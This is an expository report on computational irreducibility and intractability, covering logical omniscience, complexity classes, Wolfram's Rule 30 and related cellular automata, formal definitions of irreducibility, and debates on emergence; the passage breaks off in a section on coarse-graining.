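# Computational irreducibility and intractability: when the data fix an answer that is costly to compute

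## Two reasons an agent can lack an answer

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Agents often lack answers they need, usually because they are missing a fact or because they have all the facts but have not yet worked out what follows from them. In the first case the agent needs to look for more information, and in the second it needs to think for longer.

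Computational irreducibility and intractability are harder to classify. The known data completely determine the answer, but every known way to find it requires an enormous calculation. A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its state after n steps with substantially less work than running the n steps. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but every known method requires an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. An agent with such a problem can think for a long time and make little progress, much as if it were missing a fact. Researchers disagree about how deep that resemblance is.

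### The test of the two gifts

An agent may lack an answer because it lacks a fact about the world or because it has not done enough computation on the facts it already has. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask whether the agent would get the answer from a new fact or from unlimited computation on its existing facts. Unlimited computation here means any finite number of steps, completed instantly.

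A problem is *information-limited* when the agent's data do not fix the answer, so no amount of computation on those data would yield it. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup, an agent who knows only this cannot work out how the coin landed, but could find out by looking under the cup.

An agent asked to total a column of a thousand bills has every figure it needs. It could find the total at once with unlimited computing power, or in an afternoon with a pencil. This problem is *computation-limited* because the data fix the answer, but the agent has not yet computed it.

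A new fact could also supply the total of the bills, if the fact were "the total is 48,210 dollars". Any answer can be supplied this way, so giving the agent a fact doesn't distinguish the coin from the bills. Giving it more computation does, because that helps with the bills but not the coin.

A harder problem starts with a known hundred-digit number. Each round squares the number and keeps the middle hundred digits of the result. The problem is to find the last digit after a trillion rounds, assuming nobody knows a shortcut. The starting number and the rule fix the answer, so by the test this problem is computation-limited, as the bills are. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues more generally that a program that halts only after 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps has an output as mathematically definite as that of one that halts after ten.

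But an agent that does a thousand rounds a second would need about 32 years to finish the run. After an hour it has done 3.6 million rounds, roughly one part in 280,000, and its intermediate number is correct but gives no usable hint about the final digit. It still assigns each digit a probability of one in ten, as it did at the start. An hour spent adding the bills, by contrast, covers perhaps a quarter of the column and already narrows the total a good deal. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the same uncertainty about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. He assigns a probability of about one tenth to each possibility, although the digit does not depend on chance.

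The repeated squaring belongs to the *middle ground*: computation-limited problems in which extra computing brings the exact answer closer only slowly. What counts as slow depends on the agent. A machine that runs ten million rounds a second would finish the trillion rounds in about 28 hours, a manageable wait, but would need some 300,000 years for 10²⁰ rounds. The rule matters as much as the number of rounds. If the rule were "add seven", the agent could add seven trillion to the starting number. Computational irreducibility concerns which rules lack such a shortcut.

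The two-gifts test groups the bills with the repeated squaring, although they feel very different to anyone who has to do them, because it checks only whether one fact determines another. Aaronson writes that complexity theory tends to be unhelpful when that is all one wants to know and the length of the chain of inference doesn't matter. We can see the middle ground only when we also consider how long the chain is.

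### Why standard decision theory leaves no room for it

The usual formal account of knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. It holds that an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. Her hen always clucks, and the dog that may be there never barks. When Zoe hears the hen, she can rule out every world without a hen in the yard, but worlds with and without the dog remain possible. She therefore knows the hen is there but not whether the dog is. The account works very well when an agent is missing facts, because each new observation rules out some worlds.

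This definition oddly implies that an agent who knows the figures on the bills already knows their total. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so the bills have the same total in every world where they carry those figures. The true total therefore holds in every world compatible with the agent's information. By the same reasoning, the agent knows the result of the trillion squarings, and anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White has a forced win, which is one of Aaronson's examples. Philosophers call this property *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows.

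Nobody believes that real agents are like this. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, called the assumption "obviously mistaken" and granted that it seemed a grave objection to his own approach. His repair was to admit "impossible" worlds, which are logically impossible but which an agent cannot rule out. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare that repair with three others: listing the sentences an agent knows, restricting its knowledge to what it is aware of, and counting it as knowing only what an algorithm of its own can work out. They find that all four can describe the same states of knowledge in some settings but not in others, especially where probability is involved. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both responses Hintikka put forward fail. Aaronson objects to the bare list in particular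 because it does not explain how or why the agent knows what is on it.

Decision theory has the same difficulty. In the standard version, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, an agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and picks the act with the highest expected utility. The rules of probability require the agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it is already certain of, so Yuan's probability of one in ten for a digit of π violates them. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012) opens with Savage's admission that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

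The consequences are clearest in how the theory treats inquiry. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard asked what a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant who could reveal an uncertain quantity before the decision. The answer is the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent can expect to do if it learns the quantity before it chooses. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* defines the expected value of perfect information this way and notes that no survey or investigation could be worth more. Suppose a bet pays ten dollars for correctly calling the coin under the cup. The bet is worth five dollars on average if the agent guesses and ten if it peeks first, so the peek is worth five.

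A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967 made the idea general. A coherent agent in Savage's theory always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it, as Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises the result, which he traces back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. In symbols, with *a* for the available acts, *U* for utility and *e* for the possible results of looking:

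$$\max_a E[U(a)] \;\le\; E_e\big[\max_a E[U(a)\mid e]\big]$$

The left side is the best the agent can expect if it chooses now, and the right side is what it can expect if it looks first. If looking uses no resources and does not disturb what the agent is betting on, it cannot lower the agent's expectation, because the agent can still pick the act it would have picked without looking. Looking raises the expectation whenever some possible result would change the agent's choice.

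If the same ten-dollar bet is offered on whether the trillionth number is odd or even, a logically omniscient agent already assigns probability one to the true answer. For this agent, a calculation is an experiment with only one possible result, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and being told the answer is worth nothing. A real agent considers odd and even equally likely and would happily pay four dollars to someone who had done the calculation. The theory therefore assigns no value to the calculation this agent needs. It also can't distinguish an hour spent on the bills from an hour spent on the squarings, because it assigns both a value of zero.

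Aaronson argues against classical economics that even when rational agents have perfect information about the state of the world, acting as the theory prescribes will often be computationally intractable for them. From here on, this report considers *bounded agents*, decision-makers with limited computing steps, memory and time. A bounded agent needs to know a problem's *returns to compute*, meaning how much the agent's answer or decision improves with each further unit of computing.

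### Measuring the cost of an answer

Most people can work out in their heads whether 43 × 37 equals 1591, but finding the prime factors of 1591 is much harder, even though the answer has the same content. Aaronson takes this example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and suggests that knowing the answer here means having a method that can handle a family of similar questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources, such as time and memory, needed to solve problems, accordingly measures the difficulty of families of questions rather than single ones.

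The theory describes how the number of steps in a computation grows with the *problem size*, n, which might be the number of digits in a number to factor or the number of cities on a delivery route. Growth is *polynomial* if some fixed power of n bounds the number of steps, and *exponential* if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. For example, the grade-school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers is polynomial because it takes about n² steps. The table gives running times for both kinds of growth on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

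| Problem size n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | 0.9 microseconds | about 1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 millisecond | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁸⁴ years |

In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster could handle problems about 32 times larger if the number of steps grows as n², but it could add only about ten to n if the number grows as 2ⁿ. Exponential growth is one way that data can fix an answer that is infeasible to compute. Repeated squaring is similar, because each digit added to the number of squarings makes the run ten times longer, and one trillion takes only thirteen digits to write.

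The boundary between polynomial and exponential is a convention. Aaronson acknowledges that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far quicker in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He defends the convention because "polynomial" has matched "fast in practice" so often that researchers became comfortable with it.

*P* is, roughly, the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly (in polynomial time), however hard it is to find one. A completed Sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. Another example, which the logician Kurt Gödel raised in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, is whether a given mathematical statement has a proof of n symbols or fewer. Anyone can check a proposed proof line by line, but finding one by brute force means going through about 2ⁿ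 strings of symbols. The table's bottom row shows the case where n is 1,000.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is *NP-complete*. Examples include Sudoku (on grids of any size) and the travelling salesperson problem, which asks whether a route of less than a given length visits every city. When Aaronson wrote, nearly all complexity theorists assumed that P and NP differ, but nobody had proved it, so a fast method for all NP-complete problems had not been ruled out. This is why the definition of "intractable" refers to every *known* method.

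Some answers that are hard to compute are also hard to check. If someone claims without proof that the trillionth number ends in a 4, and the rule has no shortcut, the agent has to run the whole computation to check the claim.

NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, so it doesn't determine how well a method works on the instances an agent typically meets. Deciding whether a large number is composite is very hard for a person in general, but 432,150 is easy because it ends in zero. Such structure helps only if the method uses it. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons will not fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each, but the standard solvers of Aaronson's day, given the same claim as a logical formula, would try arrangements for an exponential number of steps. Aaronson concedes that even if P and NP differ, good rules of thumb might solve most of the NP-complete instances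 that come up in practice. He also reports that nearly all complexity theorists believe some NP problems are hard on average, a belief that modern cryptography depends on.

The last distinction is between *serial* steps, which must follow one another, and *parallel* steps, which many processors can carry out at once. Ten clerks can take a hundred bills each and then add their ten subtotals, finishing in about a ninth of the time one clerk would need. A brute-force search also divides well, since each machine can try its own share of the candidates, but the total work grows exponentially, so even a thousand machines would only cut the 40 trillion years in the table to 40 billion. In the repeated squaring, each round needs the result of the round before. Extra processors can help with the arithmetic inside a single round, but if there is no shortcut, none can start round two until round one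 is finished.

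## What computational irreducibility claims, and how much is proved

Newton's laws describe how two orbiting bodies move from one moment to the next, but a formula gives their positions at a later date directly, without tracing the orbits in between. Physicists usually hope for such formulas, but the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that they may be the exception. He introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, the absence of any such shortcut, and suggested that it applies to most physical systems.

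Proofs in complexity theory support part of Wolfram's claim. The part that matters most to a bounded agent, that irreducible systems are common, remains a conjecture. Nobody has proved irreducibility even for Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example.

### Rule 30 and Rule 90

Rule 30 is a *cellular automaton*, a row or grid of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell at every step from its own state and its neighbours' states. Its cells form a single row, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight assigned colours as a binary number.

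Rule 30 sets each cell to left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1 and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Rule 90 ignores the centre cell and sets each cell to left XOR right. Starting from one black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `00000100000` | `00000100000` |
| 1 | `00001110000` | `00001010000` |
| 2 | `00011001000` | `00010001000` |
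| 3 | `00110111100` | `00101010100` |
| 4 | `01100100010` | `01000000010` |
| 5 | `11011110111` | `10100000101` |

The centre cell of Rule 30 at step 3, for example, has 1, 0, 0 above it. Since 0 OR 0 is 0, and 1 XOR 0 is 1, the cell is black. From top to bottom the centre column is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and nobody has found a pattern in how it continues. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the first billion cells never settle into a repeating cycle and that 500,025,038 of them are black. That is about 25,000 more than half, which would be unremarkable in a billion tosses of a fair coin. The obvious way to find the colour of the centre cell at step 1,000,000 is to run the rule a million times. The pattern widens by two cells at each step, so this takes about 10¹² cell updates.

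Rule 90 has a shortcut. Its rows are those of Pascal's triangle, with 1 for each odd entry, 0 for each even one, and a white cell between neighbours. This happens because each entry in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and XOR is addition that keeps track only of odd and even. At step n, the cell x places to the right of the centre is therefore

$$\binom{n}{k} \bmod 2, \qquad k = \frac{n+x}{2},$$

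if n + x is even, and white otherwise. The binomial coefficient is enormous when n is a million, but there is no need to compute it. It is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k stands in a place where n has a 1 too.

In binary, 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000, which has twenty digits. For the cell 128 places in from the left edge of that row, k is 64, whose only binary 1 is seventh from the right. The number 1,000,000 also has a 1 there, so the cell is black. Finding this took a comparison of twenty digits instead of about 10¹² cell updates.

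An agent that wants the whole row has to write down two million cells, so it can't finish in twenty steps, but it still needs far fewer steps than a simulation would. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) sorts the 256 rules by this kind of saving. Simulating Rule 90 up to row n takes on the order of n² steps, while calculating row n directly takes only on the order of n. Rule 158 allows a similar saving because its rows repeat a short block of cells. Zwirn and Delahaye know of no comparable method for Rule 30 or Rule 110.

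An easy rule and an apparently hard one can differ very slightly. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, Rule 30 computes the new cell as p + q + r + qr, keeping only whether the sum is odd or even. Wolfram points out that removing the product qr gives Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. In the column next to Rule 150's centre column, the colour of the nth cell depends only on whether n in binary ends in an even or an odd number of zeros.

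### The argument that nothing can outrun a computer

In 1985, Wolfram argued from a correspondence between physical processes and computations. A physical theory lets someone calculate a system's later states from its present state, and the computer that does the calculating is itself a physical system. He reasoned that a shortcut is possible when the computer can perform more sophisticated computations than the system under study. But some systems are *universal*, meaning that they can carry out any computation when given the right starting state. If no physical device can compute more than a universal computer can, no predictor has the advantage over these systems that a shortcut needs. Wolfram thought this condition would hold in a finite-dimensional space where information has a finite density and travels at a finite rate.

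Wolfram later made the argument by contradiction in *A New Kind of Science*. A universal system can emulate any other system, including one built to predict it. A predictor that always finished first would then have to finish before itself, which is impossible.

The contradiction depends on how much time the emulation takes. Suppose a predictor needs half as many steps as the universal system, and the universal system needs ten steps to emulate each step of the predictor. The emulated predictor then takes five times as long as the original run, so there is no contradiction. Wolfram's argument works only against predictors whose speed-up is larger than the slowdown from emulating them.

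Universality also means only that, for any given computation, *some* starting state leads to it. It doesn't establish what happens from a simple start, such as a single black cell. Wolfram acknowledges this, and proposes a *principle of computational equivalence* to cover such cases. It states that almost every process that is not obviously simple amounts to a computation of the same, maximal sophistication, even if it starts from a simple state. Wolfram infers that practically every system whose behaviour is neither repetitive nor nested (made of smaller copies of itself, as Rule 90's pattern is) will be irreducible.

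The principle is not a theorem. Wolfram describes it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition. The evidence for it includes some very simple systems that turned out to be universal. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is, and in 2007 a prize that Wolfram had set led to a proof for a tiny Turing machine (the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape). But people judge whether a system is "obviously simple" by how it looks, and a pattern that looks complex can still be easy to predict. For example, the digits of the successive powers of 3, written in base 6 one below the other, form a complex-looking pattern that a cellular automaton generates exactly. Wolfram notes in his prize essay that predictions about this pattern nevertheless have a shortcut. Squaring a power doubles its exponent, so one can reach the millionth power with about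 twenty squarings and a few extra multiplications, instead of multiplying by 3 a million times.

Chaos theory had already drawn attention to how completely one must know a system's starting state to predict it. Wolfram argues that irreducibility is a more fundamental obstacle because it remains even when all the relevant facts are known.

### What complexity theory proves

The *time hierarchy theorem* accounts for computation time, which Wolfram's argument leaves out. In Zwirn and Delahaye's version, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in about n², where n is now the length of the input. More generally, raising the time limit by slightly more than a logarithmic factor makes new problems solvable. So some problems need a certain amount of time whatever algorithm is used.

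In outline, the proof constructs a machine D whose input is a description of some other machine M. D runs M on that same description for n² steps and then gives the opposite of M's answer. Any machine that always finishes within n² steps must give a different answer from D when the input is its own description, so it can't solve the problem D solves. D itself needs somewhat more than n² steps because emulating M adds overhead. For a well-designed universal machine, this overhead is only a logarithmic factor.

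Zwirn and Delahaye deduce that no one can speed up such a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² n. For an input of a million symbols, that is roughly 400, up to a constant factor. This is a rigorous version of Wolfram's claim that nothing can systematically predict a universal system faster than the system itself runs. However, the limit applies to the machine's behaviour over all inputs taken together, so a great many individual inputs may still have shortcuts. The proof also uses a hard problem constructed for the purpose, so the theorem gives no way to recognise a hard automaton that was not designed to be hard.

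Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal used a very slow emulation, in which the number of steps Rule 110 needed could grow exponentially with the length of the computation it was emulating. A large shortcut for Rule 110 would therefore have been compatible with its universality, since it might only have removed this overhead. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found an emulation with only polynomial slowdown. It follows that finding the colour of a given cell after t steps, from any given starting row, is *P-complete*, which means that the problem is in P and at least as hard to solve in parallel as every other problem in P.

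Hardness here concerns *parallel* computing. Rule 90 is an easy case. After a million steps from any starting row, the colour of a cell is the XOR of the starting cells for which the corresponding binomial coefficient is odd. A million and one processors could each check one starting cell, then combine their results in pairs in about twenty rounds. If Rule 110 had a method like this, with a polynomial number of processors and a number of rounds that grows only like a power of log t, then every problem in P would have one. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P cannot be solved this way. Nobody has proved this, so the conclusion that Rule 110 has no such method is conditional, much as the difficulty of NP-complete problems is.

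Even if that belief is true, P-completeness is considerably weaker than irreducibility. With one processor per cell, t steps of Rule 110 take about t rounds, so a million steps take about a million rounds. P-completeness and the belief together imply that no general method can reduce the number of rounds to a fixed power of log t, such as (log₂ t)², which is a few hundred when t is a million. They don't rule out a method that needs only about the square root of t rounds, which is a thousand for the same t. P-completeness also concerns the hardest starting rows, and a single black cell may not be one of them.

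### Defining irreducibility for one starting row

The results above concern arbitrary inputs, but Rule 30 from a single black cell has no input except the number of steps, n. As with the trillion squarings, that number takes only a few digits to write, so, as Wolfram points out, the time an irreducible run takes is exponential in the length of its input. A proof of irreducibility here would need a precise definition of what it means for the function that takes n and returns row n to have no shortcut.

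Zwirn and Delahaye show that the obvious definition of irreducibility, that nobody can reach row n without passing through every earlier row, fails because no automaton would satisfy it. A program could run Rule 30 but store every row with black and white exchanged, then swap the colours back at the end. It would never write down any of the true intermediate rows, so Rule 30 would not be irreducible by this definition, even though the program saves no work. A similar program exists for every automaton.

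They also consider and reject definitions based on how complicated the rows are. One simple automaton adds a black cell to each end of a black block at every step. The shortest descriptions of its rows get longer as n grows, but anyone can write down its millionth row immediately. And if the output at each step is only a yes or a no, a single output can't be complicated, even where the sequence is very hard to predict.

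Another option is to require only that no program be faster than simulation. Zwirn and Delahaye think this leaves out half of the idea, because a program might take just as long as a simulation while doing something quite different. The digits of π illustrate the distinction. Until the 1990s, Wolfram writes, people assumed that getting the nth digit required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them, but the calculation still takes at least on the order of n steps.

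The definition they settle on allows for a disguised path. Let Eₙ be row n of the automaton, and let T(n) be the time that the fastest possible simulation takes to write out rows 1 to n in order. A program *approximates* a simulation if, on its way to row n, it writes down pieces of data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, from which one fixed converter program can recover E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. The converter has to be quick. Its time F(n) must satisfy

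$$F(n) = o\!\left(\frac{T(n)}{n}\right),$$

which means that it becomes negligible, as n grows, in comparison with the average time for one row of the simulation. An automaton is computationally irreducible if *every* program that computes Eₙ for all n approximates a simulation in this sense. The program with exchanged colours no longer causes trouble, because undoing the exchange is supposed to count as a quick conversion.

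Their theorem is that no program can beat the simulation of an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor. Take any program M that computes every row. By the definition, M produces the data r₁, r₂ and so on, so one can insert the converter after each piece and obtain a program M′ that writes out all the true rows. M′ is a full simulation and takes at least about T(n). The conversions add up to a negligible share of T(n):

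$$\text{time}(M') = \text{time}(M) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(i) = \text{time}(M) + o(T(n)).$$

M must therefore take about T(n) as well.

In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) relaxes the converter's time limit to the same order of time as one row, noting that with any less it couldn't write out a row of a non-trivial automaton. He also separates strong irreducibility, which holds for every n, from a weaker kind that holds for infinitely many n. If f is strongly irreducible, inserting a 1 after each of its values produces a new sequence. Half of that sequence is trivial to predict, but it would be odd to call the whole sequence reducible.

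The theorem shows that an irreducible automaton has no shortcut, but not that any automaton is irreducible, which Zwirn and Delahaye leave as an open problem. Their possible candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110, the factorials, the nth prime number, and 2ⁿ in decimal notation. Their own theorem rules out 2ⁿ, because it has a shortcut. Writing out all the powers of 2 up to the millionth takes about 150 billion digits, but the shortcut for powers of 3 also works for powers of 2, and a good multiplication method handles numbers of this size quickly. Irreducibility is therefore not easy to recognise by inspection, even for people who have thought carefully about it. Zwirn's later paper offers two different candidates, without a proof for either. One of them counts the starting patterns of a cellular automaton that are still alive after n steps.

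### Attempts at a shortcut

A program can save some steps in simulating any automaton by using a larger rule that covers several steps at once. Wolfram concedes this but doubts that it reduces the effort much, because the larger rule is more complicated. The size of the tables needed for Rule 30 supports his doubt. A table that advances it by ten steps needs an entry for every block of 21 cells, about two million entries, and a table for fifty steps needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰. A general theorem also lets one speed up almost any Turing machine by a constant factor, so irreducibility has to be about how the work grows rather than the exact number of steps.

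*Hashlife*, which Bill Gosper published in 1984, is a much more effective version of the same idea. Gosper designed it for Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A block 1,024 cells wide determines the state of the 512-cell-wide square at its centre 256 steps later. Hashlife stores that result and looks it up if the same block appears again, anywhere and at any time. It builds results for large blocks out of results for smaller ones. A regular pattern contains only a few different blocks, so each doubling of the block size doubles the number of steps covered for little extra work. Hashlife can take such patterns through billions of steps almost instantly.

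The Game of Life is universal, so Wolfram's argument applies to it, but many of its patterns are easy to predict. These patterns don't refute the argument, because it concerns the rule over all starting states. An agent can therefore infer very little from the rule's irreducibility about how hard one particular pattern is to predict.

Hashlife would probably speed up Rule 30 very little. Wolfram observes that looking up blocks saves time only if large blocks recur often enough. In Rule 30's rows, all blocks seem to appear about equally often. A block of 40 cells has around 10¹² possible colourings, so a stored block may not recur for a very long time.

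*Blum's speed-up theorem*, which Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s, shows that some problems have no best program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. For such a problem, "the least work that the answer needs" has no meaning, and neither does irreducibility. Zwirn therefore considers only functions that have a best program. He reports that the problems in Blum's theorem are artificial and that few people expect a natural problem to behave this way. For cellular automata, he gives a good argument that a best program exists among those that write out all the rows, since the writing alone takes on the order of n² steps and an ordinary simulation achieves that. He assumes, without proof, that there is also a best program for finding row n alone.

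Any single answer also has a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye remark that the fastest program for one fixed piece of data is always something like "print the data". Once somebody has found the trillionth cell of Rule 30's centre column, a one-line program can produce it immediately. Their definition therefore requires one program that works for every n. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, however, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) think that Wolfram's question applies to a machine with a fixed starting state, where ordinary complexity classes do not apply. This is compatible with Zwirn and Delahaye's definition if the number of steps can still vary. If that number is fixed too, an agent's only obstacle is that it hasn't been told the answer.

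### The Rule 30 Prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram announced three prizes for questions about the centre column of the pattern Rule 30 produces from one black cell. The Wolfram Foundation offers $10,000 for each question to the first person or group to submit a correct solution. It had apparently awarded none by October 2026.

One prize is for settling whether the column ever becomes periodic. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that in Rule 30 the colours of two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left, and so on across the pattern. If both columns repeated for ever, the whole left side would repeat too, and the single black cell at the start makes this impossible. Nobody knows how to extend the argument to one column. A billion cells without a cycle are good evidence that the centre column never becomes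 periodic, but not proof. Wolfram found another automaton, with four colours, whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays at a single value for at least a million.

Another prize is for determining whether black and white cells are equally frequent in the long run. The remaining prize, which is closest to irreducibility, is for determining whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. If it does, the column also can't be periodic, because the nth cell of a periodic column can be found easily by dividing n by the length of the cycle and using the remainder.

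Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer is yes. His evidence is that every attempt to find a regularity has failed, including his own attempts with statistical tests, enumerations of simple programs and a neural network. His company's software also used a version of Rule 30 to generate random numbers for many years, and no user found a genuine flaw in them. This shows that a shortcut is hard to find. Zenil and colleagues observe that Wolfram doesn't seem to say whether he means that no shortcut exists or that nobody knows one, and they favour the second reading. An agent that has to predict Rule 30 today has no known shortcut under either reading, but under the second, a single discovery could provide one.

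Mathematicians have made little progress in proving, for any explicit problem, that no shortcut exists. Wolfram notes that almost all known lower bounds are weak and are just the time it takes to read the input. For the millionth cell, the input is twenty binary digits. He lists even a bound this small for Rule 30 among the things someone might try to prove.

A proof that computing the nth cell takes at least n steps would be enough to win the prize, although direct simulation takes on the order of n² cell updates. Such a proof would not rule out a method that finds the millionth cell in a million steps instead of 10¹². Wolfram has no doubt that regularities in the pattern could reduce the work below that of direct simulation, but he knows of no method that lowers the power of n.

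## Why irreducible does not mean unpredictable

The Rule 30 Prizes concern exact answers, such as the colour of one particular cell, but an agent making a decision often needs only an approximate one. If it needs to know what share of the next million centre cells will be black, it can answer "about half" and expect to be very nearly right, because about half of the first billion were black. Wolfram's claim that nobody can predict an irreducible system without simulating it is therefore true, at most, of some questions about the system.

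### From "irreducible" to "unpredictable"

Several philosophers have built on Wolfram's claim to explain *emergence*, in which a whole system has features that seem new and unpredictable even to someone who knows its parts. In 1997 Mark Bedau proposed that a feature is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it only by simulating the system. A formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, but one has to play or simulate a round of pinball to learn where the ball will be. Bedau appealed to irreducibility to rule out the later discovery of a pinball formula, so that weak emergence would be a fact about the machine and would not depend on what its observers know.

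Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility can't support this. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. However one defines it, irreducibility rules out prediction only by a maximal standard, meaning prediction for all cases, over unlimited time or with perfect precision.
2. Even the best predictions in science do not meet a maximal standard.
3. A process can therefore be irreducible and still be predictable in the ordinary scientific sense.

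He defends the first premise by reviewing the proposed definitions of irreducibility. One ties it to the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No single algorithm can do this for every program and every input, but many algorithms could each give correct answers for a wide range of cases.

Zwirn and Delahaye's definition depends on how running time grows, and Tabatabaei Ghomi tests it on a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, while one that doubles the total needs only n steps. But he then writes a clumsy version of the doubling program, whose overhead makes it slower than the one-by-one program until about the tenth generation. A better growth rate therefore guarantees a faster program only in the long run, but this matters little to an agent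 that wants row 1,000,000, where such an overhead is negligible.

Other authors call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard. Tabatabaei Ghomi answers that NP-hardness applies to exact solutions, and that people often find good approximate ones quickly. He cites an experiment in which an amoeba did the same. His answer doesn't cover every case, because for some NP-hard problems, finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

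For the premise about science, he uses the *Brier score*, a common measure of forecast quality. For each day, one takes the probability the forecaster gave to each outcome, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, squares the results and adds them up. The score is the average of these daily totals, and zero is perfect. Suppose it rains ten days running, and two forecasters both expect rain on the same six days and dry weather on the other four. The one who is 60% confident every day scores 0.48, and the one who is 90% confident scores 0.66. A forecast of 50% every day would score 0.5, slightly worse than the first forecaster and better than the second. Success of this kind comes in degrees, and measurement noise, rounding in computers and laws that are themselves probabilistic keep real forecasts from being perfect.

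Bedau tightened his definition in 2008, so that a feature counts as emergent if deriving it *accurately and completely* requires simulation, even if a less exact derivation does not. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that nobody predicts any real system with complete accuracy, so every physical system would now count as emergent. If Bedau relaxes the standard, irreducibility no longer guarantees anything. Making emergence a matter of degree doesn't obviously help. Paul Hovda tried to measure it by the amount of computation a derivation needs, but conceded that the amount may depend on the formal language and on how one counts steps.

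The best reply, I think it fair to say on Bedau's behalf, is that this charge of triviality runs two obstacles together.

Nobody can predict a real pendulum perfectly, because no measurement gives perfect information about its state. Bedau asks what follows from the rules and an exactly known starting state. By that standard, the ideal pendulum and Rule 90 have shortcuts and Rule 30 apparently has none, so the definition separates some systems from others. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) defends an objective account of this kind, in which irreducibility explains emergence without reference to any observer.

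One of Zwirn's examples also shows that a lower standard of prediction doesn't always make prediction easier. *Langton's ant* walks on a grid of squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, and changes the square's colour before moving on. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it starts to build a straight road, repeating the same 104 steps indefinitely. Whether the ant stays near its starting point or leaves is a rough question, yet Zwirn thinks that no mathematician who had never seen the ant could answer it without a simulation. Once the road has appeared, the agent can find the ant's position at step one trillion by dividing the remaining steps by 104. The example is consistent with Tabatabaei Ghomi's conclusion, which is only that irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability, but an agent still has to find out which rough questions about its system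 are easy to answer.

### Predicting blocks instead of cells

A systematic way to look for easy questions is *coarse-graining*, which means describing a system by blocks or averages and ignoring the detail inside them. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, applied it to Wolfram's 256 rules. They cut the row into blocks of N cells and chose a mapping P that turns each block into a single coarse cell. They then looked for a simpler automaton B that predicts the coarse cells of the original automaton A:

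$$P\big(f_A^{\,N t}\, a\big) = f_B^{\,t}\, P(a)$$

Here a is the starting row, and f_A and f_B are one step of each automaton. The left side runs the original automaton, A, for N × t steps and then blurs the result. The right side blurs the starting row and then runs the simpler automaton, B, for t steps. The two sides must agree for every starting row, so B describes the blurred picture exactly.

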